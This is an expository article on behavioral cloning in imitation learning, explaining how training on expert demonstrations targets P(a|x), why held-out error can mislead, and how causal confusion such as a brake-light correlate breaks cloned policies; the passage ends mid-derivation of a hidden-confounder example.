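# Behavioral cloning: learning to act by predicting an expert, and why the learned model ignores causes

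## How behavioral cloning turns acting into prediction

Behavioral cloning teaches a computer program to act by training it to predict what an expert would do. An engineer records what the expert observed and did at each moment, fits a statistical model that predicts the action from the observation, and then lets the model choose the actions. It is the simplest kind of imitation learning, a family of techniques that start from demonstrations of a task rather than from a reward signal or hand-written rules. People have used it to steer cars, fly simulated aircraft, move robot arms and operate websites.

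Suppose a model learns to steer a car by imitating a human driver. The driver is the *expert*, who produces the demonstrations, and the model is the *learner*. The expert can also be a scripted controller or an already trained policy (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). At any moment, the *observation*, $x$, is the picture from a camera behind the windshield, perhaps with the current speed, and the *action*, $a$, is the angle of the steering wheel. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every observation. The driver has a policy only in the loose sense of responding somehow to the road, and no one can write it down. The engineer has only the *demonstration dataset*, a log of observations and the actions that went with them. The log may leave out things the driver used, such as a horn heard from behind.

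In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) trace the idea to a 1964 paper by the engineers Bernard Widrow and F. W. Smith. Writing about the Adaline, an early artificial neuron, Widrow explained that if the state of a control system is represented as a pattern, learning to control the system becomes the same problem as learning to classify patterns. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College describe an Adaline that balanced a pole on a cart after training on 4,225 pairs of tiny images, each with the direction of a teacher's push. The best-known early system is ALVINN (Pomerleau, 1989), a neural network with 29 hidden units that steered a converted van. After training on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, it drove at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through woods. A formula for returning to the middle of the road supplied the correct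 answers for that first version; a later version learned from a human driver. For *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst and colleagues logged people flying a simulator and turned the logs into an autopilot.

### From recordings to a policy

The engineer first records each drive as a *trajectory*, an ordered sequence of observations and actions $x_0, a_0, x_1, a_1, \dots$. A camera running at ten frames a second records 36,000 observations an hour. The engineer then splits all the trajectories into $M$ separate pairs $(x_j, a_j)$ and shuffles them. The task is now ordinary supervised learning, which means fitting a function to examples of inputs with their correct outputs.

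We then choose a model with adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. The model is now usually a neural network, but Sammut and colleagues used decision trees, which are nested if-then rules that a program learns from the data.

Training then adjusts the parameters until the predictions match the record as closely as possible, and this requires a measure of mismatch, a *loss*. If the actions form a short list, such as left, straight and right, the model gives each a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$, and the standard choice is log loss:

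$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} -\log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid x_j)$$

A probability of 0.9 on the action the driver took costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. If the action is a quantity, such as a steering angle, the model can output a single number $f_\theta(x)$, and the usual choice is squared error:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \bigl(a_j - f_\theta(x_j)\bigr)^2$$

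After training, the model receives the current observation and produces an action, the car moves, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats. A run like this, in which the model's own actions determine what it observes next, is called a *rollout*.

With unlimited data, and a model flexible enough to represent any function, one can say exactly what each loss leads to. Fix one observation $x$. The expert may not always do the same thing there, so let $P(a \mid x)$ be the share of occasions on which the expert takes action $a$ when the observation is $x$. The average log loss at $x$ then splits into two parts:

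$$\sum_a P(a \mid x)\,\bigl[-\log \pi(a \mid x)\bigr] = H\bigl(P(\cdot \mid x)\bigr) + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

The first part, the entropy $H$, measures how unpredictable the expert is, and no choice of $\pi$ changes it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ is from $P$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. So the minimizer is $\pi(a \mid x) = P(a \mid x)$, the expert's conditional distribution. Squared error splits in a similar way:

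$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a - f(x))^2 \mid x\bigr] = \mathrm{Var}(a \mid x) + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[a \mid x] - f(x)\bigr)^2$$

Only the second term depends on the model, and it vanishes when $f(x) = \mathbb{E}[a \mid x]$, the conditional mean.

Log loss and squared error give different results at a fork in the road. Suppose the driver turns 20 degrees left on half the drives and 20 degrees right on the other half. A model trained with log loss learns to give each turn a probability of one half. With squared error, it learns to predict the average angle, which is zero and would steer the car between the two roads. Even with the right distribution, a policy that makes a new choice at every frame can switch directions partway through the turn. ALVINN had 45 output units for 45 directions, and Pomerleau reported that at forks it might favor two widely different directions at once, so the steering often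 oscillated between them.

Both results hold only for observations that occur in the demonstrations. Each loss is an average over the expert's data, so it does not depend on what the model predicts for observations the expert never encounters.

Current systems use the same method. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) connects this to behavior cloning by treating the text so far as the observation and the next token as the action. Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by using websites and software tools, fit the scheme even more closely. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of them learn by supervised fine-tuning on expert sessions, which reinforcement-learning researchers call behavior cloning. The paper's training formula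 is the log loss above, where $x$ is a web page or a tool's output and $a$ is a click, a tool call or a piece of text. If an environment offers a reward that a program can check, developers often clone first and then apply reinforcement learning.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) tested four policies trained by imitation on a low-cost robot arm. Some of them use diffusion or flow matching, in which a network learns to turn random noise into an action in small steps. Their losses have a different form, but the target is still the expert's action given the observation, and the ideal result is again $P(a \mid x)$.

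### What the reduction throws away

A cloned policy is a *discriminative model*, which means it predicts the output from the input without modeling how the input arose. A generative model of driving would also have to describe how the road, the weather and the driver's earlier steering combine to produce the camera image. Much of cloning's appeal is that it skips this step, since a steering angle is far easier to predict than the next image. But skipping it also means, as de Haan and colleagues stress, that training ignores the causal structure of the interaction between expert and environment.

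Training discards some information that was in the recording. Shuffling removes the order of events, and log loss treats every pair as an independent draw, which Santana notes ignores the dependence between consecutive actions. After the shuffle, the data doesn't show which picture came first, so it can't show that a change in the view resulted from turning the wheel. An engineer can restore some history by including recent frames in $x$, but the training algorithm treats those frames like any other input.

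Training ignores the effects of actions as well as the order. The log records what happened after each of the expert's actions, but the loss does not use this information. The log contains nothing about actions the expert did not take. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to book flights from recordings of successful bookings. Because it has never received the error message that follows an invalid date, it has had no practice recovering from that error.

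A log of an expert's actions doesn't include the reasons for them. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 1995) describes this problem in data from three people who each flew a simulator 30 times, leaving a record of about 90,000 control actions. A pilot takes at least a second to respond to a sudden event, and often prepares the response before the event happens. Each action should therefore be paired with whatever prompted it, rather than with the state of the aircraft at the instant the stick moves, but Bain and Sammut saw no way of knowing what the prompt was. Instead, they paired each action with the situation some time earlier and built the same delay into the autopilot. The clones completed the flight plan, and flew smoothly because the induction program had pruned away many of the pilots' slips. But they had no representation of a goal, and could fail entirely in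 a situation outside the range of the training data.

### Held-out error and rollouts

Engineers usually check a supervised model by measuring its *held-out error*, the prediction error on data not used in training. In behavioral cloning, these data are expert demonstrations. Held-out error closely reflects how well a photo-labeling program will work in use, because the program's labels don't affect which photographs it sees next. It is a less reliable measure for a driving policy, whose actions affect what it observes next.

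Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested how closely prediction error tracks driving success. They trained 45 steering models in a driving simulator, varying the data, the network and the training procedure. At several stages of training, they compared squared error on held-out drives with the share of trips completed, using a town and weather that were new to the models. Among the half with lower error, the correlation between error and success had a magnitude of only 0.39. Two models had similar held-out error, but one crashed in every trial, typically because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way, while the other completed most of its trips. A second of bad steering in a bend can have little effect on an error averaged over many thousands of frames.

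Cowling found a starker result on a real robot arm, using 82 saved versions of four policies, 25 held-out demonstrations and 930 rollouts. Within a single policy, lower error on held-out actions went with more success, but no more strongly than the number of training episodes did. Across policies, the relationship reversed, and the policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. Part of the explanation may be that in some rollouts the arm never started to move. For one policy, held-out error predicted success well once those rollouts were excluded. The study covered one arm and four policies, so the reversal may not carry over to other robots, but it is stronger evidence that held-out error can be badly misleading.

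The usual diagnosis is *distribution shift*, the difference between the observations in the demonstrations and those that the learner meets in its own rollouts. Foster and colleagues write a rollout as a loop in which, at each step $h$, the policy draws an action and the environment then draws the next state:

$$a_h \sim \pi(x_h), \qquad x_{h+1} \sim P_h(x_h, a_h)$$

The policy $\pi$ thus helps to generate its own inputs. Training minimizes the average loss over observations that arise when the expert is acting, but during a rollout the learner acts instead. If the learner always did what the expert would have done, it would see the same observations and there would be no distribution shift. A real learner makes small errors, which might leave the car a little to the right of where the driver would have kept it. The dataset has few pictures from that position, so the next prediction is likely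 to be worse, and the deviations can accumulate over a long task.

Pomerleau warned that a network needs examples of how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving. Codevilla and colleagues found that prediction error is also a better indicator of driving success when the test includes views away from the expert's path. When they computed held-out error on drives with deliberate steering disturbances, its correlation with success rose from 0.39 to 0.54. Adding views from two cameras pointing 30 degrees to either side raised it to 0.77. The DAgger method has the expert label observations from the learner's own rollouts, which reduces the mismatch but requires an expert to be available.

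Distribution shift can expose two different faults. In the first, the car reaches a view of the road that is missing from the dataset. In the second, every element of the view is familiar, but the policy depends on one that correlated with the expert's actions only because the expert was driving. More data from the same kind of drive would plausibly help with the first fault, but it may do nothing for the second, which requires some causal vocabulary to describe.

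### Causal graphs and interventions

A *causal graph* is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Consider a car with automatic wipers. Rain ($R$) makes the wipers run ($W$), and rain makes the driver slow down ($A$). The driver pays no attention to the wipers, so there is no arrow between $W$ and $A$:

$$W \leftarrow R \rightarrow A$$

A *structural causal model*, which de Haan and colleagues call a functional causal model, adds an equation for each variable. The equation computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term $E$ that stands for everything outside the graph:

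$$R = E_R, \qquad W = f_W(R, E_W), \qquad A = f_A(R, E_A)$$

Rain is a *confounder* here, a common cause that makes wiper use and slow driving occur together although neither affects the other. It is a *hidden confounder* if the learner does not observe it. The wipers are a *nuisance variable*, an input that correlates with the expert's action in the demonstrations but does not cause it.

Suppose it rains in 200 of 1,000 minutes of driving. The wipers run in all 200, and also in 50 dry minutes because of dirt on the sensor. The driver goes slowly in 180 of the rainy minutes and in one dry minute out of ten, whether or not the wipers are running. *Conditioning* on the wipers being on means picking out the 250 minutes in which they ran and looking at what the driver did. The driver was slow in 180 + 5 = 185 of them, so

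$$P(A = \text{slow} \mid W = \text{on}) = 0.74$$

An *intervention*, written $do(W = \text{on})$, means reaching in from outside and switching the wipers on in all 1,000 minutes. In the graph this deletes the arrow from $R$ to $W$. In the equations it replaces the one for $W$ with the constant "on" and leaves the others as they were. The driver is slow in 180 + 80 = 260 minutes, as before, and so

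$$P(A = \text{slow} \mid do(W = \text{on})) = 0.26$$

A learner whose only input was the wipers would predict 0.74, because the conditional probability minimizes log loss. On any held-out drive in the same climate, it would predict the expert about as well as that input allows. If someone switched the wipers on by hand on a dry day, the car would probably slow down.

ALVINN, the network that steered Pomerleau's van, is an early example of a system trained to avoid this kind of mistake. It had one input from the previous image, which indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings. Besides a steering direction, the network had to output the same judgment for the current image. The two judgments nearly always agree, so the network could have scored well on that output by copying the input. Pomerleau therefore gave the input random values early in training, until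 the network had learned to make the judgment from the image. In causal terms, he intervened on the input, which broke its link to the road.

In cloning, the causal graph extends over time. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous observation and action together as the confounder, which influences every part of the current observation, including the parts the expert responds to and the parts that only accompany them, such as a dashboard light that turns on with the brake. In a rollout, the learner's actions replace the expert's in this graph, so correlations that depended on the expert's past behavior may no longer hold. De Haan and colleagues therefore model distribution shift as an intervention on the observation. A policy robust to this shift needs $P(a \mid do(x))$, what the expert would do if something other than the expert's own driving had produced $x$. Training with log loss on demonstrations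 gives $P(a \mid x)$ instead.

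## Why the training objective cannot tell causes from correlates

With unlimited data, the log loss of a cloned policy $\pi$ becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\sum_{x,a} P(x,a)\,\log \pi(a \mid x)$$

On the right-hand side, only the joint distribution $P(x,a)$ comes from the world. It is the share of recorded moments in which each observation occurs with each action. If two different causal graphs, each with suitable equations, produce the same $P(x,a)$, then any given policy has the same loss under both, and the best policy under both is $\pi(a \mid x) = P(a \mid x)$. Squared error also depends on the world only through $P(x,a)$. A larger network or a longer recording doesn't help, because neither changes $P(x,a)$.

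### Two graphs, one table

Two variables are enough to show this. Suppose a log of 1,000 moments of driving records whether a lamp on the dashboard was lit and whether the driver was braking:

| | Braking | Not braking |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 180 | 20 |
| Lamp off | 20 | 780 |

The lamp may be a brake indicator. The driver then brakes in 200 of the moments for reasons unrelated to the lamp, and the lamp comes on in 90% of those and, because of a faulty contact, in 2.5% of the rest. But the lamp may also be a collision warning. It then comes on in 200 moments, and the driver brakes in 90% of them and in 2.5% of the rest. Both accounts produce this table, and under both the best prediction when the lamp is on is a 0.9 probability of braking. But if a mechanic rewires the lamp so that it is always lit, the driver still brakes 20% of the time if the lamp is a brake indicator, and 90% of the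 time if it is a collision warning.

The same trick works for any table of two variables, since the product rule lets us write the joint distribution either way round:

$$P(a)\,P(\ell \mid a) = P(\ell)\,P(a \mid \ell)$$

The left side describes a world in which the action causes the light, and the right side describes one in which the light causes the action. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (2025) gives this pair of graphs as an example of structures that match under observation but differ under intervention. Minimizing log loss is the same as maximizing likelihood, and *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) explains that maximum likelihood cannot choose between two causal models that can produce exactly the same set of distributions, even with a very large dataset. According to *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021),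 even an arbitrarily expressive neural network cannot predict the effects of interventions from observational data alone.

With three or more variables, recordings can carry some causal information, but they don't always. In an example from *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), rain wets windshields and drivers with wet windshields turn on their wipers, but the joint distribution fits just as well if wipers wet the windshield and wet windshields cause rain. A common effect of two separate causes does show up in the data, because the causes are independent overall but become dependent when we look only at cases with a given effect. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, gave a graphical criterion for when two causal graphs are equivalent. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) gives the usual modern form: two graphs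 imply the same conditional independences exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same *v-structures*, places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet.

A log with many variables may rule out some causal graphs. Cloning doesn't use this information, because $P(a \mid x)$ is still the best policy under the training objective even when the independences in the log would identify a single graph.

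Timestamps help a little, since an effect cannot come before its cause. But Schulte and Poupart (2024) note in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that a coarse log can lose this ordering by giving the braking and the brake light the same time index. The policy then receives an effect of the action as an input for predicting that action. A finer log would put the light after the braking that caused it, but the light would still come before the next decision to brake and would still predict it.

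### The brake-light car

De Haan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary cars whose networks have the same architecture. Car A's network receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Car B's network receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both networks reach a low training loss, but on the road B drives well and A does not, because A has learned to brake only when the brake light is on. The extra information led to worse driving, which is the telltale symptom of the problem. In the 2018 workshop version of the paper, de Haan and colleagues stress that such a light is a true correlate of braking, not a spurious one. The correlation isn't an accident of a small sample, so a network that relies on it also predicts well on held-out drives, and the failure is not overfitting in the usual sense.

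Adding numbers to the example shows how the best predictor can be a useless driver. A pedestrian is in the road half of the time, and whether one is there stays the same from one time step to the next with probability 0.95. The expert sees perfectly and brakes exactly when a pedestrian is present. The light shows whether the expert braked at the previous step. The learner receives the light and the output of a camera system, which is right about the pedestrian 90% of the time, with errors that are independent across steps. Nothing the car does affects the pedestrian.

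In the demonstrations, a lit brake light means that a pedestrian was present one step ago and is therefore still present with probability 0.95. Suppose the light is on but the camera reports a clear road. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on, camera clear}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.095}{0.140} \approx 0.68$$

Even when the camera contradicts it, the light is the better bet. Now suppose that someone switches the light on by hand. It no longer carries any information about the pedestrian, which leaves only the camera:

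$$P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}),\ \text{camera clear}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.10}{0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.90} = 0.10$$

The other combinations follow in the same way:

| Light | Camera | Share of demonstration steps | P(brake), light as recorded | P(brake), light set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | pedestrian | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| on | clear | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| off | pedestrian | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
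| off | clear | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

In every row of the "as recorded" column, the likelier action is the one the light shows, so the most accurate policy follows the light. It agrees with the expert on 95% of demonstration steps. A policy that follows only the camera agrees on 90%, so an engineer comparing held-out accuracy would pick the one that follows the light.

In a rollout, though, the light shows the learner's own previous action. A policy that follows the light therefore repeats its first action forever, either braking or driving, whether or not a pedestrian is present. Since a pedestrian is present half the time, this policy agrees with the expert on 50% of steps in the long run. The camera-only policy still scores 90%, because the camera's output doesn't depend on the car's earlier actions.

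A policy that samples its actions from the fitted probabilities, instead of always taking the more likely one, does not get stuck permanently. It agrees with the expert on about 93% of demonstration steps. In a rollout, let $m$ be the long-run share of steps on which the policy is right. The light then matches the current situation with probability $0.95m + 0.05(1-m)$. The policy is right with probability 0.963 when the light matches and 0.290 when it doesn't, and solving for $m$ gives about 0.82. Sampling therefore makes the failure less severe, but the policy still does worse than one that has no access to the light.

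The brake light is correlated with the expert's present action because the pedestrian who caused the braking at the previous step, and so turned on the light, is probably still in the road. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the example the same structure, with the road hazard as the common cause of the braking and the light.

We apply $do$ only to the light because the learner's actions will break the light's connection to the road but not the camera's. If we also set the camera's output by hand, it too would lose its link to the pedestrian, and the expert would brake half the time whatever the two inputs showed.

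The frequency that a car would encounter depends on its policy and is not always 0.10. Under the camera-only policy, the light repeats the camera's previous report, which still carries some information about the road now. When the light is on and the camera reports a clear road, a pedestrian is there about 41% of the time, which is below one half, so following the camera is still the right choice. The interventional figure of 0.10 describes the extreme case in which the light has lost all connection with the road, which happens in a rollout of the policy that follows the light. If that policy starts by braking, the light stays on whatever the road is like, and an expert asked to label the steps would say "brake" on 10% of those where the camera reports a clear road. DAgger collects labels of this kind, so it can obtain the interventional figure without anyone setting the light directly.

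### When the two probabilities agree

The gap between 0.68 and 0.10 exists because the camera sometimes misses the pedestrian and the light supplies the missing information. With a perfect camera, the light would add nothing. The expert would brake when the camera reported a pedestrian, regardless of how the light came to be on or off, and $P(a \mid x)$ would give the right answer.

$P(a \mid x)$ and $P(a \mid do(x))$ agree when the observation contains every direct cause of the expert's action and no effects of that action, and any remaining influence on the action is noise unrelated to the observation. The action is then $A = f(X_{\text{causes}}, E)$ with $E$ independent of $X$, so it doesn't matter whether the causes' values were observed or set by intervention. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a theorem that cloning can match the expert's performance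 under a similar condition. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, study an expert who also responds to a factor missing from the log. They prove that cloning and its interventional counterpart choose the same actions if the missing factor is independent of what the learner observes, but in general differ if it is not. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, use the case where the two distributions agree to argue that many supposedly causal failures come from limited data or restricted models.

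The agreement between the two probabilities determines what to do only for observations that occur. In the original story, the light comes on the instant the driver brakes. If the driver brakes for every pedestrian and for nothing else, the recordings always show a pedestrian and a light together, or neither. Four rules then have zero loss: brake for a pedestrian, brake for the light, brake for either, and brake only for both together. More drives of the same kind would not distinguish them, so the network's architecture, starting weights and optimizer determine which rule it learns. But when a pedestrian first steps in front of the learner's car, the light is off, and the car keeps going if it learned to brake for the light or only for both together.

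Combinations that are rare but present in the data cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose again that the camera is perfect, but the light lags by one step. The two now disagree on 5% of steps, and the best predictor follows the camera. A network that has learned only to follow the light is already right on the other 95%, so its average loss is low and provides only a weak signal for further learning. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies agents that learn by reinforcement learning when to search the web and when to run code. It measures this kind of reliance by splitting the data into groups and subtracting the average error from the error in the worst group. For the network that follows the light, the average error is 0.05 and the error in the worst group is 1, so the gap is 0.95. A single error averaged over all the held-out data would not reveal this gap. Unlike when the combinations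 are missing altogether, enough training on enough of these disagreements can still correct the network.

Neither does more data help when the true cause is harder to read than its correlate, as with the 90% camera. If the situation persists with probability $p$ and the camera is right with probability $c$, then

$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on, camera clear}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)c}$$

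and this exceeds one half exactly when $p > c$. The light wins every disagreement as soon as the world changes more rarely than the camera errs. Recording more often makes this worse. If the log had twice as many steps per second, the same pedestrians would persist from one step to the next with probability of about 0.974, and the camera would have to be that accurate on every frame before the best predictor preferred it.

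*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot task in which two inputs similarly compete to predict the action. The robot must pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top of it. Both motions appear equally often in the demonstrations, but each is paired more often with one background color, and a background is probably easier to detect than a stacked book. The researchers tested the policy in front of the white background that usually accompanied horizontal pulls. Demo-SCORE, a method that trains classifiers to separate failed from successful states, appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, mistaking a correlate for the cause as the policy had. Another method, Cupid, identified the demonstrations of horizontal pulls against white. After the researchers rebalanced the dataset accordingly,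 the success rate was 84%.

### What it takes to get the interventions right

De Haan and colleagues prove that if a learner with a causal model matched the expert's answers to every interventional question, its model would have to contain the right causal graph. They treat the observation as a list of components $X_1, \dots, X_n$, each of which may or may not be a direct cause of the action $A$. This gives $2^n$ candidate graphs, which differ only in the arrows from the components to the action. Three components give eight candidates, and thirty give more than a billion.

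Their Proposition 1 takes the expert's true graph $G^*$ and the learner's graph $\hat G$, each with its own equations. If the two models agree on $p(A \mid do(X))$ for every observation and every action, and both are *faithful*, then $\hat G = G^*$. The proof looks at what an intervention leaves standing. Setting $X$ from outside deletes every arrow into $X$, including those from the previous state and action. The only connection that can remain between a component $X_i$ and the action is a direct arrow from one to the other. So the components that are independent of the action after the intervention are those without an arrow:

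$$I_G = \{\, i : X_i \perp A \text{ after } do(X) \,\} = \{\, i : \text{there is no arrow } X_i \to A \,\}$$

Two models with the same $p(A \mid do(X))$ have the same components in $I_G$. Their graphs are therefore missing the same arrows, so the graphs are the same.

Faithfulness means that the distribution contains no independences beyond those the graph implies. The proof relies on it to infer from independence that there is no arrow. For example, suppose a driver brakes when exactly one of two signals is lit, and a separate fair coin toss sets each signal. Braking is then independent of each signal taken alone, although both signals cause it. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) mentions a more familiar violation, in which one variable affects another along two paths and the two effects cancel out.

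The proposition is about modeling interventions exactly, so it does not imply that a policy with the wrong graph must drive badly. In the worked example, the expert looks at the road, so the camera's classification does not cause the expert to brake, but the policy that relies on it is still right nine times out of ten. The proof also assumes components that correspond to causes and nuisance variables, and the individual pixels of a camera image do not.

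### Looking for the graph in the recordings

An engineer might try to find the causal graph in the demonstrations before training the policy. *Causal discovery* tries to infer such graphs from data. Its constraint-based methods, of which the PC algorithm is the best known, test which variables are independent of each other given which others, then look for graphs that imply the same pattern. For cloning, the test conditions on the previous observation and action, $Z^t = (X^{t-1}, A^{t-1})$. If the model is faithful, a component $X_i^t$ of the current observation is a cause of the action $A^t$ exactly when it still carries information about $A^t$ once $Z^t$ is known.

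The test gives a sensible answer in the worked example: it would keep the camera and drop the light. Once the previous action is known, the light adds no information, because it only repeats that action. The camera still helps predict the next action. After a step on which the expert braked, the probability of braking again is 0.99 if the camera reports a pedestrian and 0.68 if it reports a clear road.

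It failed on MountainCar, a simulated control task with a small state and a choice of a few actions. De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observation as a nuisance variable, a setup they also used to test cloned policies. Then they estimated the *mutual information* between each component and the expert's action, which is the average number of bits that knowing the one contributes to predicting the other:

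| Component of the observation | Information about the action | Information about the action, given $Z^t$ |
|---|---|---|
| First state variable (cause) | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second state variable (cause) | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (nuisance) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

On its own, the previous action looks about as good as the better of the two true causes. Given $Z^t$, all three figures drop almost to zero, so a discovery algorithm would conclude that nothing in the observation causes the expert's action. The previous action is part of $Z^t$, so its true figure in the last column must be zero and the 0.027 bits must be estimation error. The figures for both true causes are smaller than that error.

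This happens because the simulator computes the new state exactly from the previous state and action, so $Z^t$ already determines the state variables. This violates faithfulness, since the graph has arrows from state to action but the two are independent given $Z^t$. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes the general case of a chain $U \to V \to W$ in which $V$ is a function of $U$. Given $U$, $V$ adds no information about $W$, so the PC algorithm deletes the link between $V$ and $W$. Given $V$, $U$ adds no information about $W$ either, so the algorithm also deletes the link between $U$ and $W$, leaving $W$ without any cause. The same thing happened in MountainCar, where $U$ is the previous state, $V$ the current state and $W$ the expert's action.

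Real recordings are noisier than this simulator, but many parts of them can still be predicted with certainty from the past. De Haan and colleagues point to anything that stays constant, such as the frame of the car at the edge of the image or a goal that appears in every observation. For example, a robot told to fetch the red cup receives that instruction at every step. The instruction is a cause of what the expert does, but it adds no information beyond what the previous step already contained.

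The 2018 version of the paper called correlates "impossible to distinguish from true causes". The 2019 version changed this to "usually very difficult", which fits the evidence better, but it still concludes that passive discovery is inapplicable when part of the state is deterministic and that active interventions are necessary. Some methods partly overcome this limit. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) lists several algorithms that use extra tests to detect deterministic relations, but they find the graph only up to an equivalence class and ignore hidden confounders. Strong assumptions about the noise or the form of the equations can distinguish graphs that independence tests cannot. All of these methods require someone to define the variables, which is a large part of the problem for a camera image.

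### Changing the objective

One could also keep the recordings and aim at something other than $P(a \mid x)$. Schulte and Poupart write the usual goal of cloning as a match between the expert's policy $b$ and the learner's policy $\pi$ in every state $S$, and propose replacing it with a match under intervention:

$$b(A \mid S) \approx \pi(A \mid S) \quad\longrightarrow\quad b(A \mid do(S)) \approx \pi(A \mid do(S))$$

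The new goal is called *causal behavioral cloning*. For a light that comes on when the driver brakes, $P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$ is close to 1, but $P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}))$ equals $P(\text{brake})$, the driver's overall rate of braking. Using the light therefore does not help a learner meet the new goal.

Schulte and Poupart also suggest the simpler remedy of removing effects of the action from the input, as masking the dashboard does. This makes sense for a light that responds to the current action. It is harder to apply to effects of earlier actions, because they include the car's speed and lane position, which every driver needs to know.

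The new objective was a proposal for future research and came without a training method. Recordings give $P(a \mid x)$, but finding $P(a \mid do(x))$ also requires either new experiments or additional assumptions. Bo and Ghassami describe one sufficient set of assumptions. In one of their examples, a driver chooses how hard to brake based on the car's current motion $s$ and the road's grip a moment earlier. The log contains the motion and a noisy sign of the grip, such as wheel slip, but not the grip itself. The target is the action the driver would choose most often if someone set the motion to $s$ and left the grip to vary as it usually does.

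They recover this target by using the previous motion and the wheel slip as two separate clues to the grip. Fix $s$, and suppose that grip, slip and previous motion each take $k$ values. The log yields a table $F_A$ of how often each action follows each previous motion, a table $F_W$ of how often each slip reading does, and a list $f$ of how common each slip reading is overall. Each of these hides a sum over the unknown levels of grip:

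$$F_A = BQ, \qquad F_W = MQ, \qquad f = Mp$$

Here $B$ holds the driver's action probabilities at each level of grip, $Q$ the probability of each level given the previous motion, $M$ the slip readings that each level produces, and $p$ the overall frequency of each level. No one can observe any of these four, but most of them cancel:

$$F_A\,F_W^{-1} f = BQ\,Q^{-1}M^{-1}\,Mp = Bp$$

The product $Bp$ is exactly the target, the driver's action probabilities averaged over the usual mix of road conditions. The calculation requires that $F_W$ has an inverse, which fails if the clues carry too little information about the grip. It also requires that every motion in the log can occur at every level of grip, and that the slip reading depends on the grip alone. The resulting policy takes only $s$ as input, so recalibrating the slip sensor cannot change its actions, but it also cannot use the sensor's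 accurate information. Bo and Ghassami accept that cloning with the measurement included is often the sensible choice when nothing changes between training and use.

They tested the method on hourly records from intensive-care patients. The records contained real vital signs but no treatment decisions, so the researchers wrote a rule to act as the expert. When they changed the measurement noise between training and testing, the cloned policy that used the measurement became much less accurate, while the causal policy stayed stable. The rule used the current vital signs and an earlier lactate level, as the assumed graph requires, so the test could not show how well the method would work with clinicians whose decisions do not fit that graph.

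## Theory of cloning an expert who sees more than the learner

Human drivers hear horns and screeching tires, but a driving dataset may contain only pictures. Even with unlimited demonstrations, cloning recovers only $P(a \mid x)$. If the expert also responds to something the log leaves out, $l$, this is an average over the possible values of $l$:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_l P(l \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, l)$$

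A policy that samples from this average takes each action as often as the expert does, but not on the same occasions. With more data, the learner can estimate the average more precisely, but it still cannot tell which value of $l$ applied at a given moment.

### The hidden tail light

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example in which this halves the learner's reward. Drones film a highway from above, and an engineer wants to use the footage to train a policy that sets a car's acceleration. The footage shows the positions and speeds of the car and the car in front, but not the front car's tail light, which the human driver also watches.

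The example reduces every variable to 0 or 1. Let $X$ be the positions and speeds, $L$ the tail light, $A$ the driver's acceleration and $Y$ the reward, a measure of how well the driver did that the log does not contain. $X$ is a fair coin toss, and so is $U$, which stands for everything else that affects the light. The symbol $\oplus$ is *exclusive or*, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match, and $\neg$ swaps 0 and 1. The equations are

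$$L = X \oplus U, \qquad A = X \oplus \neg L, \qquad Y = A \oplus X \oplus L$$

Anything combined with itself by exclusive or gives 0 and drops out. Putting the driver's rule into the reward gives

$$Y = (X \oplus \neg L) \oplus X \oplus L = \neg L \oplus L = 1$$

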